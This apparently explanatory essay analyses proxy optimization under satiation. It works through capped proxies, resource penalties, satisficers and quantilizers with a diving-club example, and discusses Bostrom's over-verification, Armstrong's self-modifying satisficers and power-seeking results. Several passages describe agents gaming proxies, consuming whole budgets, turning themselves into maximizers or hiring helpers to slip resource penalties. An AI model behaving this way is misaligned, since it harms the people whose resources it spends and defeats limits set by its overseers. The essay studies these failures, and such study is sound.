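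For the diving club, we compared the headroom with the value of the omitted goods lost. The same comparison works for any number of attributes, provided that true utility is a sum of separate terms. Let uⱼ be the value of each rewarded attribute, with starting amount xⱼ and satiation point xⱼ*, and let vₖ be the value of each omitted attribute, with starting amount yₖ and lower bound bₖ. Suppose that the agent takes every rewarded attribute to its satiation point or beyond. By Theorem 1, it also takes every omitted attribute to its lower bound. True utility therefore changes by

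Σⱼ [uⱼ(xⱼ*) − uⱼ(xⱼ)] − Σₖ [vₖ(yₖ) − vₖ(bₖ)].

The first sum is the headroom and the second is the value lost, so people end up worse off than they started exactly when the value lost exceeds the headroom. In Neth's example, the headroom is 3 − 2 = 1 and they lose 2, so true utility falls by 1. If they start with more than enough of a rewarded attribute, its headroom is zero.

Part of this test still holds when the agent leaves some rewarded attributes short of satiation, or when too much of an attribute harms people. In both cases people gain less than the full headroom, so they still end up worse off if the value lost exceeds it. But a loss smaller than the headroom no longer guarantees that they come out ahead. For example, a proxy might reward canisters and wetsuits but lead the agent to spend everything on canisters, so the members would never get the benefit of the wetsuits.

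The test can fail when attributes depend on each other. If each canister needs a regulator and the proxy omits regulators, the members lose the regulators and can't use any of their canisters. Assigning a separate value to each attribute then makes little sense, and we have to compare whole states, as Actual Balance does.

The test also does not depend on how capable the agent is, once it can satiate people in every rewarded attribute. If the budget in Neth's example increases from 20 to 1,025, an agent that maximizes x will reach 10. People who always want more x go from 4 to 10, so a more capable agent makes the proxy better for them. People who have enough at 3 still get a benefit of only 3.

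Satiation also matters when a proxy rises strictly with every attribute but weighs some of them wrongly. The frontier is the set of states from which no attribute can rise unless another falls. Cross and colleagues prove that if the set of feasible states is bounded, some proxy of this kind will push true utility to η or lower exactly when some state on the frontier is worth η or less. They assume that true utility also increases strictly, but their proof uses only its continuity, so the result applies to people who satiate. In Neth's example, satiation reduces the lowest true utility on the frontier from about 4.25 to 3, so a badly weighted proxy can produce a worse outcome.

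### Revising the proxy

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell suggest replacing the proxy at regular intervals. They prove that if the proxy counts the attributes with the highest sensitivity, any small improvement in it will also increase true utility. The proof assumes the agent wastes no resources and reduces other attributes only to free resources for the ones it is increasing. As people get more of a rewarded attribute, its sensitivity falls, and it eventually drops out of the proxy. For a satiable attribute, this should happen before people have enough of it, since its sensitivity will have fallen below that of an attribute the proxy omits.

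They also prove that people can reach the best feasible state if each new proxy contains the most sensitive and the least sensitive attributes and the agent keeps all the others constant. A satiated attribute has a sensitivity of zero, so it would be a natural choice for the least sensitive one. The agent would then, for instance, sell surplus canisters to pay for a radio. These proofs assume smooth curves, so they don't cover a curve with a sharp corner at the satiation point.

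Neth objects that this approach requires people to measure every attribute and how much it matters in each state, and people usually use a proxy because they can't do that. He suggests a less demanding approach, in which people stop the agent when they notice things getting worse, then look for a better proxy. But they may not notice in time, especially if the effects are delayed.

Satiation can make a coming loss of true utility harder to notice. In the table above, true utility stays at 5 while x rises from 3 to 4, so the agent might seem harmless but no longer very productive. True utility then falls from 5 to 3 while x rises by only another quarter of a unit. Each unit of x takes twice as many resources as the one before it, so the agent has to give up all of y for that small increase. If the agent increased x at a steady pace, people would have little time to react.

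### Having many best states

So far, satiation has made maximizing a proxy more dangerous, but Cross and colleagues also have a result suggesting the opposite. Suppose the world has finitely many possible states and people rate each one from 0 to 1, where 1 means perfect. Training gives an agent its own ratings and ensures that they differ from people's in at most a share β of the states. The agent's ratings are catastrophic if, as the agent becomes more powerful, they lead it to one of the states people rate lowest, whatever optimization method it uses.

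If people don't rate any state as perfect, and don't rate all states the same, a single error is enough to make the agent choose one of the worst states. The agent only has to rate that state as perfect, even if it agrees with people about all the others. In the paper's example, an AI agent controls two switches at a railway junction, with two trains approaching. People rate the outcome 0.9 if both trains go straight, 0.7 or 0.4 if one of them turns, and 0 if both turn and crash. An agent that rates the crash at 1 and agrees with people about the other three states has an error rate of 25 per cent, and it will cause the crash.

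If people rate some states as perfect, the agent must make more errors for its ratings to be catastrophic. It must give each perfect state a lower rating, because otherwise it might settle on one of them, and it must also give one of the worst states its highest rating. Theorem 4.2 says that if people use at least three different ratings, catastrophic ratings can exist exactly when

β ≥ (number of perfect states + 1) / (number of states).

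With 100 states, a catastrophic agent must have an error rate of at least 2 per cent if one state is perfect and 31 per cent if thirty are. In the railway example, if people rated the state where both trains go straight as 1 instead of 0.9, a catastrophic agent would have to be wrong about at least two of the four states.

Satiation can create many perfect states, but usually only if people have enough of everything that matters. If they have enough canisters but still want more of everything else, a limited budget still has a single best use. The diving club can divide ten whole units in eleven ways. One division is best if only canisters satiate, but four are best if members also have enough of everything else at three units. If we rate the best divisions as perfect, the agent must be wrong about at least two divisions in the first case and at least five in the second.

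The result is limited to ratings that lead to disaster under every method of optimization. Cross and colleagues warn that an agent whose ratings do not meet this condition can still leave people below their best outcome, depending on how it optimizes. Suppose that thirty of 100 states are perfect, and that the agent's only error is to rate the worst state as perfect too. Its error rate is 1 per cent, but it rates thirty-one states as equally good and so has no reason to avoid the worst one.

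The protection also depends on counting every difference in ratings as an error, however small. In another version of the model, the states form a continuous range, and an error counts only if it is larger than some tolerance α. Cross and colleagues prove that catastrophic ratings then always exist, no matter how small α and β are. Their construction lowers the ratings of all the perfect states by less than α, so none of these changes counts as an error. It then adds a narrow spike that raises the rating of one of the worst states to 1. The spike can be so narrow that people would almost never find it by sampling states at random. Having many perfect states does not help, because the agent can rate all of them slightly below the spike.

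These theorems show that catastrophic ratings exist, but not how likely training is to produce them. Cross and colleagues describe the spiked ratings as unnatural and expect the most natural ratings that pass a strict test to match people's values well. To estimate the probability of a catastrophe, one would need to know how likely training is to produce each possible set of ratings. One could assume that simpler ratings are more likely, but Cross and colleagues point out that the estimate would then depend heavily on how one measures simplicity.

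## Capped proxies when outcomes are certain

A cap on a proxy deliberately creates ties among top-rated states, so the agent has no reason to prefer one of them to another. Suppose the diving club tells its buyer that only the first four canisters count, so the proxy changes from x to min(x, 4). The rest of the ten-unit example stays the same. Canisters are worth 8x − x² up to x = 4 and 16 beyond that, everything else is worth 2 per unit, and the club starts with no canisters and a true utility of 20. We also assume the buyer knows exactly what each purchase will bring, because otherwise the buyer might spend spare money on becoming surer of having four canisters.

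### Where the proof stops working

The proof that an agent drives every omitted attribute to its minimum (Theorem 1) requires the proxy to rise whenever the agent moves resources from an omitted attribute to a rewarded one. When the proxy is capped at four canisters, it rises only while the buyer has fewer than four. A buyer with three canisters and seven units of everything else can move one unit and raise the score from 3 to 4. A buyer with five canisters who moves another unit still scores 4, so five canisters already maximized the proxy.

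With the cap, the theorem implies only that the buyer ends with at least four canisters, and so with between zero and six units of everything else. The best of these tied states, with exactly four canisters, is worth 28 to the members. The worst is worth 16, the same as the outcome with no cap. If the buyer is equally likely to stop anywhere on the budget line from x = 4 to x = 10, the buyer gets three units of everything else on average, and expected true utility is 22. More states tie if the buyer may also leave money unspent. If every affordable state with at least four canisters is then equally likely, the buyer gets two units of everything else on average, and expected true utility is 20, the same as before the club employed a buyer.

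Theorem 2, on unlimited harm, breaks down in a similar way. Its proof needs a feasible state that scores higher than every acceptable one. If some acceptable state already reaches the cap, no such state exists, so harm is still possible but no longer guaranteed. For example, if the buyer can sell the club's boat and reduce everything else to −5, the ties extend to x = 15. The worst of them is then worth 6, as it was without a cap, and the average along the budget line is 17.

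A cap also has to be low enough for the buyer to reach. With ten units to spend and a cap of twelve, there are no ties, and the buyer puts everything into canisters.

Neth defines two measures of the loss from maximizing a proxy. Ideal proxy loss is the highest possible true utility minus the true utility at the proxy's maximum, and actual proxy loss is the true utility at the start minus the true utility at that maximum. When several states maximize the proxy, he suggests either assuming the worst of them or assigning probabilities to them. The highest possible true utility in the example is 29, so the capped proxy has an ideal loss of 13 at worst, 7 on average along the budget line and 1 at best. The actual loss is 4 at worst and −2 on average, so true utility rises by 2 on average. Neth also points out that finding and maximizing true utility is worthwhile if doing so uses up no more utility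 than the ideal loss. Members who expect the worst of the tied states should therefore give up as much as 13 units of utility for a full account of what they want, and members who can count on the best should give up at most 1.

Catastrophic ratings lead to bad outcomes under every method of optimization. The capped proxy isn't catastrophic in this sense, because one of its maxima is worth 28, but some methods still take the club to 16.

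Cross and colleagues describe two methods of optimization. One immediately puts all its probability on a single top-rated state, which could be any of those tied for the top. The other, the Boltzmann optimizer, starts with an initial probability p(x) for each state. It multiplies each p(x) by e^(k·g(x)), where g is the proxy and k is the agent's optimizing power, and rescales the results to add up to 1. Tied states are all multiplied by the same factor, so their relative odds stay the same however large k becomes. If the buyer is at first equally likely to choose any of the eleven divisions into whole units, a large k brings the probability of the four divisions with fewer than four canisters close to zero and leaves the other seven equally likely. More power makes the buyer more likely to reach the cap, but how the buyer uses the other six units still depends on the initial probabilities.

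### What can break the tie

A penalty on resource use can break the tie. If the buyer loses c points for every unit moved out of everything else, the objective becomes min(x, 4) − cx. Each of the first four canisters then gains 1 − c, and each later one loses c. For any c strictly between 0 and 1, the buyer stops at exactly four canisters and true utility is 28, so the club can choose c without knowing what fuel or a radio is worth. If c is above 1, the buyer purchases no canisters and true utility stays at 20.

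This depends on what happens to the resources the buyer doesn't use. In the example, they stay in everything else. Suppose instead that the club gives the buyer ten units of cash and charges the buyer for spending on anything, including fuel. The buyer buys four canisters and returns six units of cash. The members reach 28 if the treasurer spends that cash on fuel and equipment, but only 16 if the grant lapses at the end of the year.

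A resource price is itself a simplified measure, and the agent will save on the resources it includes by using more of those it leaves out. If the price includes money but not the volunteers' time, the buyer will send them on a two-day drive to save a pound on four canisters.

Buying in fixed quantities is another complication. If canisters come only in crates of three, a buyer facing a price below 1/3 per canister takes two crates, because the fourth canister is worth more points than the second crate costs. The members then get 24. If the price is between 1/3 and 1, the buyer takes one crate and the members get 29.

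Without a resource price, the outcome may depend on the buyer's habits. A buyer who moves one unit at a time and stops once the score no longer rises will end at four canisters and 28. This habit doesn't help a club that has already spent all ten units on canisters, because the buyer has the maximum score and no reason to sell any. A small resource price would help here too. If the supplier takes canisters back at full price, a buyer who loses c points for each unit tied up in canisters will sell six of them.

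Chance may also break the tie, as in the averages above. But any influence can break a tie, and a small inducement to buy more is as decisive as a small price on buying more. A supplier who offers the buyer a free lunch with every order of ten canisters could bring the club down to 16.

### Where to put the cap

The table shows true utility under several caps, first with a small resource price and then with no price. With no price, the buyer may choose any division of the ten units that reaches the cap.

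| Cap | With a small price | Best tie, no price | Average tie, no price (whole units) | Worst tie, no price |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 25 | 29 | 23.6 | 16 |
| 2 | 28 | 29 | 23.4 | 16 |
| 3 | 29 | 29 | 22.9 | 16 |
| 4 | 28 | 28 | 22 | 16 |
| 7 | 22 | 22 | 19 | 16 |

With a small price, the buyer stops at the cap, so the best cap is the turning point, x = 3. A cap at the satiation point, x = 4, is slightly too high. This matters because people find it much easier to say when they have had enough of something than when the money would do more good elsewhere. Here the mistake lowers true utility by only 1, but if everything else is worth 6 per unit, stopping at four canisters leaves the members worse off than at the start. A cap of 1 would leave them slightly better off, with 61 instead of 60.

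When there is no price, lower caps do better on average than higher ones because the ties with a lower cap include some states with few canisters. The worst case is still 16 for every cap in the table.

The strongest argument for a cap with a price is that the loss from misplacing it doesn't grow with the budget. A cap of 7 loses 7 compared with the best plan whether the budget is ten units or a hundred, while an uncapped buyer with a hundred units loses 193. With ten units, any cap between 0 and 8 leaves the members better off than they were at the start. So the cap doesn't need to be exact, as long as something stops the buyer from using the rest of the budget.

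A gradual cap behaves differently because the result depends on the size of the penalty. Suppose the proxy equals the canisters' value to the members minus a penalty of c per unit. The buyer then stops where 8 − 2x = c, or x = 4 − c/2. At c = 2 the buyer stops at three canisters, the turning point, and true utility is 29. The buyer stops there because everything else is worth exactly 2 per unit, so the penalty stands in for the attribute that the proxy omits. At c = 4 the buyer stops at two canisters and true utility is 28. To set the penalty well, the club needs to know roughly what the omitted goods are worth, which it was trying to avoid measuring.

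### Satisficing

The idea of accepting whatever is good enough comes from the economist Herbert Simon. In *A Behavioral Model of Rational Choice* (1955), he argued that people lack the information and computing ability to find the best option. Instead, they set an aspiration level, such as an acceptable price for a house, and treat every outcome as either satisfactory or unsatisfactory. He later called this satisficing. If outcomes are certain and four canisters are affordable, a satisficer who wants at least four accepts the same purchases as an agent that maximizes min(x, 4), where x is the number of canisters bought. If four aren't affordable, the capped maximizer buys as many as it can, but the satisficer finds no purchase acceptable.

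Simon also proposed that people choose among satisfactory options by examining the possibilities one after another and taking the first that is good enough, so the choice depends on the order of the search. A buyer who starts from the club's present spending and considers gradually larger orders will settle on four canisters, while one who reads a supplier's catalogue from the most expensive package down may settle on ten.

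Simon also thought that aspiration levels adjust. They rise when satisfactory options are easy to find and fall when such options are hard to find, so usually only a few remain in the end. This is sensible for a person pursuing their own wants, but it would be a mistake for an agent working from a proxy, because a buyer who finds four canisters easy to get, and so raises the target to five, then six, ends up where the uncapped buyer did.

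Researchers in machine learning have studied the same threshold in bandit problems, where an agent repeatedly chooses among options, called arms, whose average payoffs it must learn by trying them. *Satisficing as competitive Bayesian weighting* (2026) considers a version in which the agent tries to choose an arm with a payoff above a satisfaction level S, rather than maximize its total payoff. If S is so high that only the best arm exceeds it, satisficing and optimizing are the same task. Similarly, if the diving club's target were ten canisters, the buyer would have only one acceptable purchase, the same one the uncapped buyer makes.

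Stuart_Armstrong argues that the real problem with satisficers is that their behaviour is undefined. Nobody has specified what counts as the minimum needed to reach a goal, although people imagine that a satisficer will do only that. Suppose an agent will be satisfied if a button gets pressed once, and it could press the button in the next minute. It would be just as satisfied if it rebuilt itself as a maximizer that presses the button, or if it wrote an enormous piece of fan fiction, made strangers online think of inventive ways to press the button, and then used the best of them. Designers who want the agent to have little effect on the world have to add that requirement deliberately.

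This objection is a general form of the diving club's problem. The club's tied options differ only in how they divide ten units, so the worst is no worse than what an uncapped buyer would choose. A more capable agent has far more options that are good enough, and some of them may be worse than anything a maximizer of the same proxy would choose. A resource price rules out many of these, because most elaborate plans use a lot of resources, but it doesn't rule out a harmful plan that uses few.

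### Quantilizers

Jessica Taylor proposed a more precise rule in *Quantilizers* (2016). A quantilizer starts with a base distribution, which assigns a probability to each action, such as the probability that a person would take it. It ranks the actions by the proxy, keeps the top fraction q of the probability, and picks an action at random from that part. At q = 1, it imitates the base distribution. As q approaches zero, its choice approaches the highest-scoring action that the base distribution includes.

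MIRI's *New paper* (2015), the announcement of Taylor's work, presents quantilization as a formal version of satisficing and considers the objection that a satisficer might build a maximizer, since that is an effective way to reach a threshold. Building a maximizer isn't necessarily a good way to quantilize, and a quantilizer will avoid it if such delegation is bizarre under its base distribution. Armstrong's satisficer has no base distribution to distinguish ordinary ways of getting a button pressed from extraordinary ones.

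The quantilizer keeps only a fraction q of the probability and rescales it to 1, so no action becomes more than 1/q times as likely as it was in the base distribution. This leads to the main guarantee that, if harm is never negative, the expected harm is at most 1/q times what the base distribution would cause. According to MIRI, Taylor shows that choosing from the top 10 per cent of actions causes at most ten times as much expected harm as relying on the base distribution, and choosing from the top 1 per cent at most a hundred times as much. She also shows that no other strategy with the same limit on expected harm does better.

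In the diving club, suppose ten previous buyers, each with ten units to divide, bought 1, 2, 2, 3, 3, 3, 3, 4, 4 and 10 canisters. A quantilizer that treats these ten purchases as equally likely gives the following true utilities.

| Purchases it draws from | Ranked by x | Ranked by min(x, 4), ties broken at random |
|---|---|---|
| All ten | 26.9 | 26.9 |
| Top half | 26 | 26 |
| Top fifth | 22 | 24 |
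| Top tenth | 16 | 24 |

Without a cap, the quantilizer makes the one reckless purchase more often as q gets smaller, and always makes it at q = 0.1. With the cap, that purchase ties with the two purchases of four canisters, so the quantilizer makes it at most a third of the time. The 1/q guarantee holds throughout, but it is loose. The ten buyers fell 2.1 short of the best outcome on average, so at q = 0.1 the guarantee limits the expected shortfall to 21, while the actual shortfall without a cap is 13.

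Quantilizing therefore doesn't remove the need to break ties. Carey (2019) notes in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?* that Taylor's definition allows any order among actions with the same proxy score. At q = 0.1, the one purchase at the top of the capped ranking could then be worth 28 or 16 to the members. Drawing at random from all the tied purchases breaks the tie using past behaviour, so the result depends on how sensible that behaviour was.

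In the table, no quantilizer does better than imitation, because most previous buyers were close to the turning point. Suppose they had instead bought 0, 0, 0, 1, 1, 1, 1, 2, 2 and 3 canisters, for an average true utility of 24.5. Drawing from the top fifth would then give 28.5 and copying the top purchase would give 29, because pushing towards the proxy helps when people have been doing too little of something.

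Carey shows when a quantilizer is the best choice. He treats true performance as the proxy score plus an unknown remainder, and assumes only that the remainder isn't too low on average in a set of human demonstrations. If the remainder has an upper limit, so that the proxy can badly overestimate performance but not badly underestimate it, quantilization gives the best guarantee. If it has only a lower limit, the best guarantee comes from either imitating the demonstrations or maximizing the proxy. If it has neither limit, only imitation has any guarantee.

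He also tested quantilizers in three simulated tasks, each with a flawed proxy. One agent drove a car between two hills, where the aim was to finish quickly but the proxy rewarded being far to the right. Another controlled a hopping robot that was supposed to move forward without falling, but its proxy rewarded leaning forward. The third played video pinball for points, and its proxy left out a penalty for trapping the ball between two bumpers. The agents that maximized the proxy scored high on it but did badly at the real task in all three cases, and the quantilizers did better.

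In the hopping task, a quantilizer with q = 0.01 did much better than an agent that copied all the demonstrations, but in the other two tasks the quantilizers did somewhat worse than imitation. Only the pinball task met the conditions for a theoretical guarantee, so the guarantee didn't predict where quantilizing would work best. Carey gives two possible reasons for such gaps between theory and results. The quantilizers learned from a sample of demonstrations rather than the full base distribution, and they only approximated the behaviour that the theory describes.

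According to MIRI, Taylor's method depends strongly on the choice of base distribution and works poorly in repeated games and when ordinary actions tend to have very high or very low expected utility. An example in *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) uses other methods but illustrates the broader danger of relying on closeness to a base distribution. The base distribution in the example earns an average true reward of 0.3085. With one proxy, a flexible optimizer raises this to about 0.666, then lowers it to 0.398 as optimization gets stronger, while a method that can make only limited adjustments ends at 0.603. A second proxy overrates an output close to the base distribution, and optimizing it lowers the true reward from the start. The limited method then ends with a true reward of about 0.042 and a proxy reward of 0.870.

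*Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* limits optimization in a similar way, with a penalty that keeps the agent close to an even mixture of the best policies available to someone who knows nothing about the world. Lowering a parameter λ, which represents optimization pressure, keeps the agent closer to this mixture. The paper's result that some proxy then improves on the present requires some of these policies to work better in practice than others, because otherwise optimizing a proxy could not shift the agent toward better ones.

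### Consumers who have had enough

Economists face the same question about unused resources when some consumers are satiated. Suppose Ann and Ben each own ten units of the only good in their economy. Ann wants exactly four, and any more would be a nuisance. Ben always wants more. A market won't produce the obvious arrangement, in which Ann keeps four units and Ben has the other sixteen.

At a price of p per unit, each has an income of 10p from what they own. Ann buys four units for 4p and leaves 6p unspent. Ben spends all his income and gets ten units. Together they demand fourteen of the twenty units available. Lowering the price doesn't help, because Ben's income falls in proportion and he can still afford only ten. At a price of zero he demands an unlimited amount, so no price makes demand equal to supply. Walras's law, that people spend all they have, fails here by the 6p that Ann doesn't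 spend.

If each of them also receives a dividend, meaning extra purchasing power worth six units of the good, both have 16p. Ann still buys four units and Ben now buys sixteen, so demand is twenty and the market clears. Ann leaves 12p unspent, equal to the two dividends combined. The dividends let Ben use purchasing power that Ann was indifferent to, without creating any goods.

This outcome is efficient, meaning nobody can gain without someone else losing. Ann is already consuming her single best amount, so any change to it would make her worse off. Ben could gain only by having more than sixteen, which would have to come from Ann's four. The same reasoning applies with many people and goods if every satiated consumer has one best bundle. For nobody to lose, those consumers would have to keep what they have. Anyone else could gain only with a bundle that costs more than they can spend,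 so the new bundles together would cost more than all the goods that exist.

Jacques Drèze and Heinz Müller developed a version of this idea in *Optimality Properties of Rationing Schemes* (1980), for economies with fixed prices. When prices can't change, people can get more of one good only by giving up other goods of equal value, so each person has a best trade, even if they would like more of everything. In their model, people also have coupons as a second kind of money, with a coupon price for each good, and they analysed when the resulting allocations are efficient.

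Robert Aumann and Drèze, in *Values of Markets with Satiation or Fixed Prices* (1986), studied how large the dividends should be. They used the Shapley value, a game theory rule that pays each participant their average contribution over all the orders in which people could join a group. In large markets, this rule leads to equilibria with dividends, and the size of a person's dividend depends on what they can trade, not on their tastes. So it makes sense for Ann and Ben to get the same six units, although only Ben uses his. Andreu Mas-Colell's *Equilibrium Theory with Possibly Satiated Preferences* (1992) gives everybody an equal allowance of this kind. He called the allowance slack, but it is extra spending power, unlike the diving club's slack, which is resources the agent has no use for.

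The example changes if units beyond the fourth neither help nor hurt Ann. At any positive price, she is then equally happy to consume any amount from four to ten. If she keeps all ten, Ben buys ten, and the market clears without a dividend. But this outcome is wasteful, because she could give Ben six units at no loss to herself.

The first welfare theorem, that market equilibria are efficient, fails here. Its proof assumes that anything Ann likes as much as her present bundle must cost at least her whole income. That is false if she is satiated, because she likes four units as much as ten, and four cost 6p less. The saving exactly covers Ben's extra six units.

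Dividends don't guarantee an efficient outcome in this case either. With an equal dividend worth d units, for any d from 0 to 6, there is an equilibrium in which Ben buys 10 + d and Ann keeps 10 − d. A dividend of six makes the efficient outcome possible, but only if Ann chooses to keep no more than she needs. If storing each unit takes her even a little effort, four units is her only best choice, and the market clears only with a dividend of six. This effort has the same effect on Ann as a small resource price has on the diving club's buyer.

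## Capped proxies under uncertainty, over time and with one open-ended goal

A capped proxy limits how much an agent can earn, but not how much the agent will spend to earn it. The diving club's buyer had no use for six of the ten units because the buyer knew exactly what each purchase would bring, did not have to look after the canisters afterwards and wanted nothing else. If any of these conditions fails, a buyer who can never earn more than 1 point may still spend the whole budget.

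### Spending to be sure

Suppose the supplier makes mistakes, so when the buyer spends m, the number of canisters that arrive, x, is m plus a random error. The error has a standard normal distribution, a bell curve centred on zero with about two-thirds of errors between −1 and 1. The buyer earns 1 point if x is at least 4 and nothing otherwise, so the expected score is the probability that x is at least 4. This equals Φ(m − 4), where Φ(z) is the probability that the error is below z.

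| Money spent | Probability of at least four canisters | Added by the last unit |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.50 | 0.34 |
| 5 | 0.84 | 0.34 |
| 6 | 0.977 | 0.14 |
| 7 | 0.9987 | 0.02 |
| 8 | 0.99997 | 0.001 |
| 9 | 0.9999997 | 0.00003 |
| 10 | 0.999999999 | 0.0000003 |

The tenth unit adds about 3 in 10 million to the probability of success. A buyer with no other use for that unit spends it anyway, although it would give the members 2 units of true utility if spent on fuel or equipment. With uncertain deliveries there are no ties, so the buyer always ends at ten.

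Some insurance against the supplier's mistakes is worth buying. If the members value having at least four canisters at 16 and having fewer at zero, they do best when the buyer spends about 5.5 units, which gives an expected true utility of 23.9. The buyer instead spends all ten units, which lowers their utility from 20 at the start to 16.

If each unit of the resource has a price of c, the buyer stops once another unit adds less than c to the probability of success. The buyer spends about 6.7 at a price of 0.01 and about 8.1 at a price of 0.0001. Even a tiny price soon outweighs the remaining gain, because the bell curve has a thin tail and large errors are extremely rare. The members end with 22.5 at the higher price and 19.9 at the lower one, which is slightly worse than where they started.

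Other risks shrink much more slowly. Suppose the buyer is searching for hidden faults and must double the inspections to halve the chance that one remains. If m inspections leave a 1/m probability of failure, the buyer's score after paying for resources is 1 − 1/m − cm, which is highest at m = 1/√c.

| Price per unit | Spending when the error follows a bell curve | Spending when the probability of failure is 1/m |
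|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 6.7 | 10 |
| 0.0001 | 8.1 | 100 |
| 0.000001 | 9.1 | 1,000 |

With a budget of 100 units and a penalty of 0.0001 points per unit spent, the buyer leaves about 92 units unspent in one case and none in the other. The members would have to know how quickly the risk falls to predict which will happen. The penalty's effect also depends on its size relative to the reward. If the club awards 100 points for success instead of 1, the penalty must rise to 0.01 to have the same effect.

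The philosopher Nick Bostrom made the argument about certainty in *Superintelligence* (2014). He used the term infrastructure profusion for an AI system that turns most resources into infrastructure for its goal, at people's expense. According to *Superintelligence 12*, a set of reading-group notes on the book, this can happen even if the goal is only to make ten paperclips, because the system always gains more by becoming surer that there are ten than by doing nothing. *Paperclips broad and narrow scope goals*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, calls this the over-verification problem and quotes Bostrom's explanation that the system may never rule out having hallucinated the paperclips or having false memories of making them.

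This argument requires more than a doubt that never reaches zero. Further resources must also reduce the doubt, at least slightly, and the system must have no better use for them. If the system thinks there is a one-in-a-billion chance that it is hallucinating, and that no amount of checking could change this, then it gains nothing by checking.

*Paperclips broad and narrow scope goals* suggests that this second condition is why people don't behave like Bostrom's system. Most people have several aims, and endlessly checking on one would take time from the others. But the essay also describes a system that wants an Armani suit, a Prada bag and a Rolex watch, and that could use the whole planet to check whether they are fakes. Having several satiable wants only divides the budget. If the diving club's buyer earned another point for getting at least four regulators, from an equally careless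 supplier, the buyer would spend five units on each aim and succeed at each with probability 0.84. With twenty units, the buyer would spend ten on each. Members would get their fuel only if one of the buyer's aims required it.

A reader of Forethought, a research group's newsletter, proposed training AI systems to have diminishing marginal utility so that they don't burn resources to be "really really really sure". This would not be enough by itself, because the buyer already gains nothing from having more than four canisters and gains less and less from each unit spent on certainty. Those shrinking gains are still positive, so the buyer stops only if spending more has some downside that outweighs them.

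### Settling for less than certainty

A simpler remedy is to tell the agent what level of certainty is enough. Commenters on *Superintelligence 12* suggested a level such as 89 to 95 per cent. A buyer who needs only a 90 per cent chance of getting four canisters can stop at about 5.3 units if the supplier's error follows a bell curve, and at 10 if the probability of failure is 1/m.

This buyer is a satisficer as defined in Stuart_Armstrong's *Satisficers want to become maximisers* (2011), meaning that it is content once its expected utility reaches a set level. If each paperclip is worth 1 and the level is 9, a satisficer is content as soon as it is 90 per cent sure of having made ten. It doesn't need to make more or keep counting them.

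One commenter pointed out that this agent would also accept a gamble with a probability of 10⁻¹⁰⁰ of producing 10¹⁰¹ paperclips, since the expected number is ten. An agent that maximizes the expected value of min(paperclips, 9) would reject the gamble and make nine paperclips, but it would have Bostrom's problem, because it would keep recounting them. Setting a minimum for the *probability* of success, as in the 90 per cent rule, avoids both problems but still lets the agent do far more than it needs to.

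Armstrong's main argument is that a satisficer able to modify itself has an easy way to reach its threshold, which is to become a maximizer. If E is the expected value, then

E[U if a maximizer of U exists] ≥ E[U if a satisficer of U exists],

because a maximizer always takes the decision with the highest expected utility, while a satisficer sometimes takes another. He excepts cases in which others punish an agent for being a maximizer. Now suppose that the satisficer has found a complicated plan that would reach its threshold. It could carry out the plan itself, or it could turn itself into a maximizer and leave the maximizer to carry out the plan. If rewriting itself is simple, that is the easier course.

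Like the earlier button example, the inequality shows that becoming a maximizer is acceptable to a satisficer, not that the satisficer prefers it. Armstrong's conclusion that we should expect satisficers to be as dangerous as maximizers therefore depends on how easy the change is and how the agent chooses between acceptable options.

A commenter called BruceyB found a case in which a satisficer does have a reason to become a maximizer. Sally is a satisficer who needs an expected nine paperclips, and she is about to appear on a game show that begins with a coin toss. If she loses the toss, she gets eight paperclips. If she wins, the host offers her nine, and if she turns those down, she gets ten. As a satisficer she would take the nine, so before the toss she expects (8 + 9)/2 = 8.5, which is too few. A maximizer would turn down the nine and expect (8 + 10)/2 = 9. Sally can therefore reach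 her threshold only by becoming a maximizer before the show.

Other commenters replied that Sally doesn't need to rewrite herself if she chooses a whole strategy at the start and sticks to it. She would plan to refuse the nine, and when several strategies reach her threshold she would still choose among them as before. This answers the example, but it means a satisficer whose threshold is hard to reach behaves like a maximizer.

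A satisficer could also build a maximizer to do the work, and the maximizer might keep going after the satisficer is content. *It's Hard to Get Robust Laziness*, from the If Anyone Builds It online supplement to the book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, makes this argument about an AI that dislikes effort. A very lazy person may seem safe until they see a chance to create a hard-working servant who will do everything for them from then on. *Can we just make it lazy?*, also from If Anyone Builds It, summarizes the point as "Satisficing AIs aren't a stable equilibrium."

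A resource price can fail to prevent this if it covers only the buyer's own spending. Suppose that the buyer pays 0.01 for each unit and can hire an assistant for 0.02. Working alone, the buyer spends 6.7 units and scores about 0.93. If the assistant's spending is free, the buyer hires the assistant, who spends all ten units, and scores 0.98, so the price has made delegation attractive. If the buyer must also pay for what the assistant spends, hiring the same assistant yields only 0.88, and the buyer does better working alone.

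A penalty of this second kind is also stable. An agent that maximizes the probability of success minus a penalty for all the resources used, by itself or by anything it builds, has no reason to remove the penalty from its objective, because its successor would then use more resources than the agent thinks worthwhile. One commenter on Armstrong's post similarly argued that an agent will get around any limit that lies outside its utility function. Armstrong replied that an agent with the limit inside just maximizes a bounded utility function, and the two agreed that their disagreement was mostly about wording.

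Yudkowsky and Soares doubt that training could instill such a limit deeply enough. They accept that developers could, at great expense, penalize an AI for working too hard on practice problems, but they predict a superficial change that would not survive the further training needed to make the AI capable of, say, curing cancer. This is mainly because a plan to push the world in some direction has a simpler and more stable structure than a plan to push it a little, not too much, and without building anything that pushes harder. They also expect companies to avoid lazy AIs because hard-working ones are more profitable. The claim about structure is a forecast based on their reading of past research, and they describe the lazy servant as a simplification of a reason that is harder to convey. Their argument raises doubts about how to give an agent a resource price, but not about how an agent with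 one would behave.

### Counting the acceptable options

Armstrong's argument leaves open which acceptable option a satisficer will take. Turner and Tadepalli (2022), in *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power*, approach this by counting options. Their satisficer picks with equal probability from all options whose expected utility is at least some threshold t.

They illustrate the method with the video game Pac-Man. A ghost will kill the player on one side, and the player can reach a cherry or an apple on the other. Suppose that the utilities of the three outcomes are 10, 5 and 0 in some order, and that t = 3. In two of the six possible orders, death is worth 0, so the satisficer always survives. In the other four, death and one of the fruits are both good enough, so it survives half the time. Averaged over the six orders, it survives with probability 2/3.

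A maximizer survives in four of the six orders, which also gives 2/3. The satisficer's threshold doesn't affect the average, provided that at least one outcome reaches it, because the agent's choice depends only on the values assigned to the outcomes. Each of the three outcomes is therefore equally likely across all the orders, and two of them involve staying alive.

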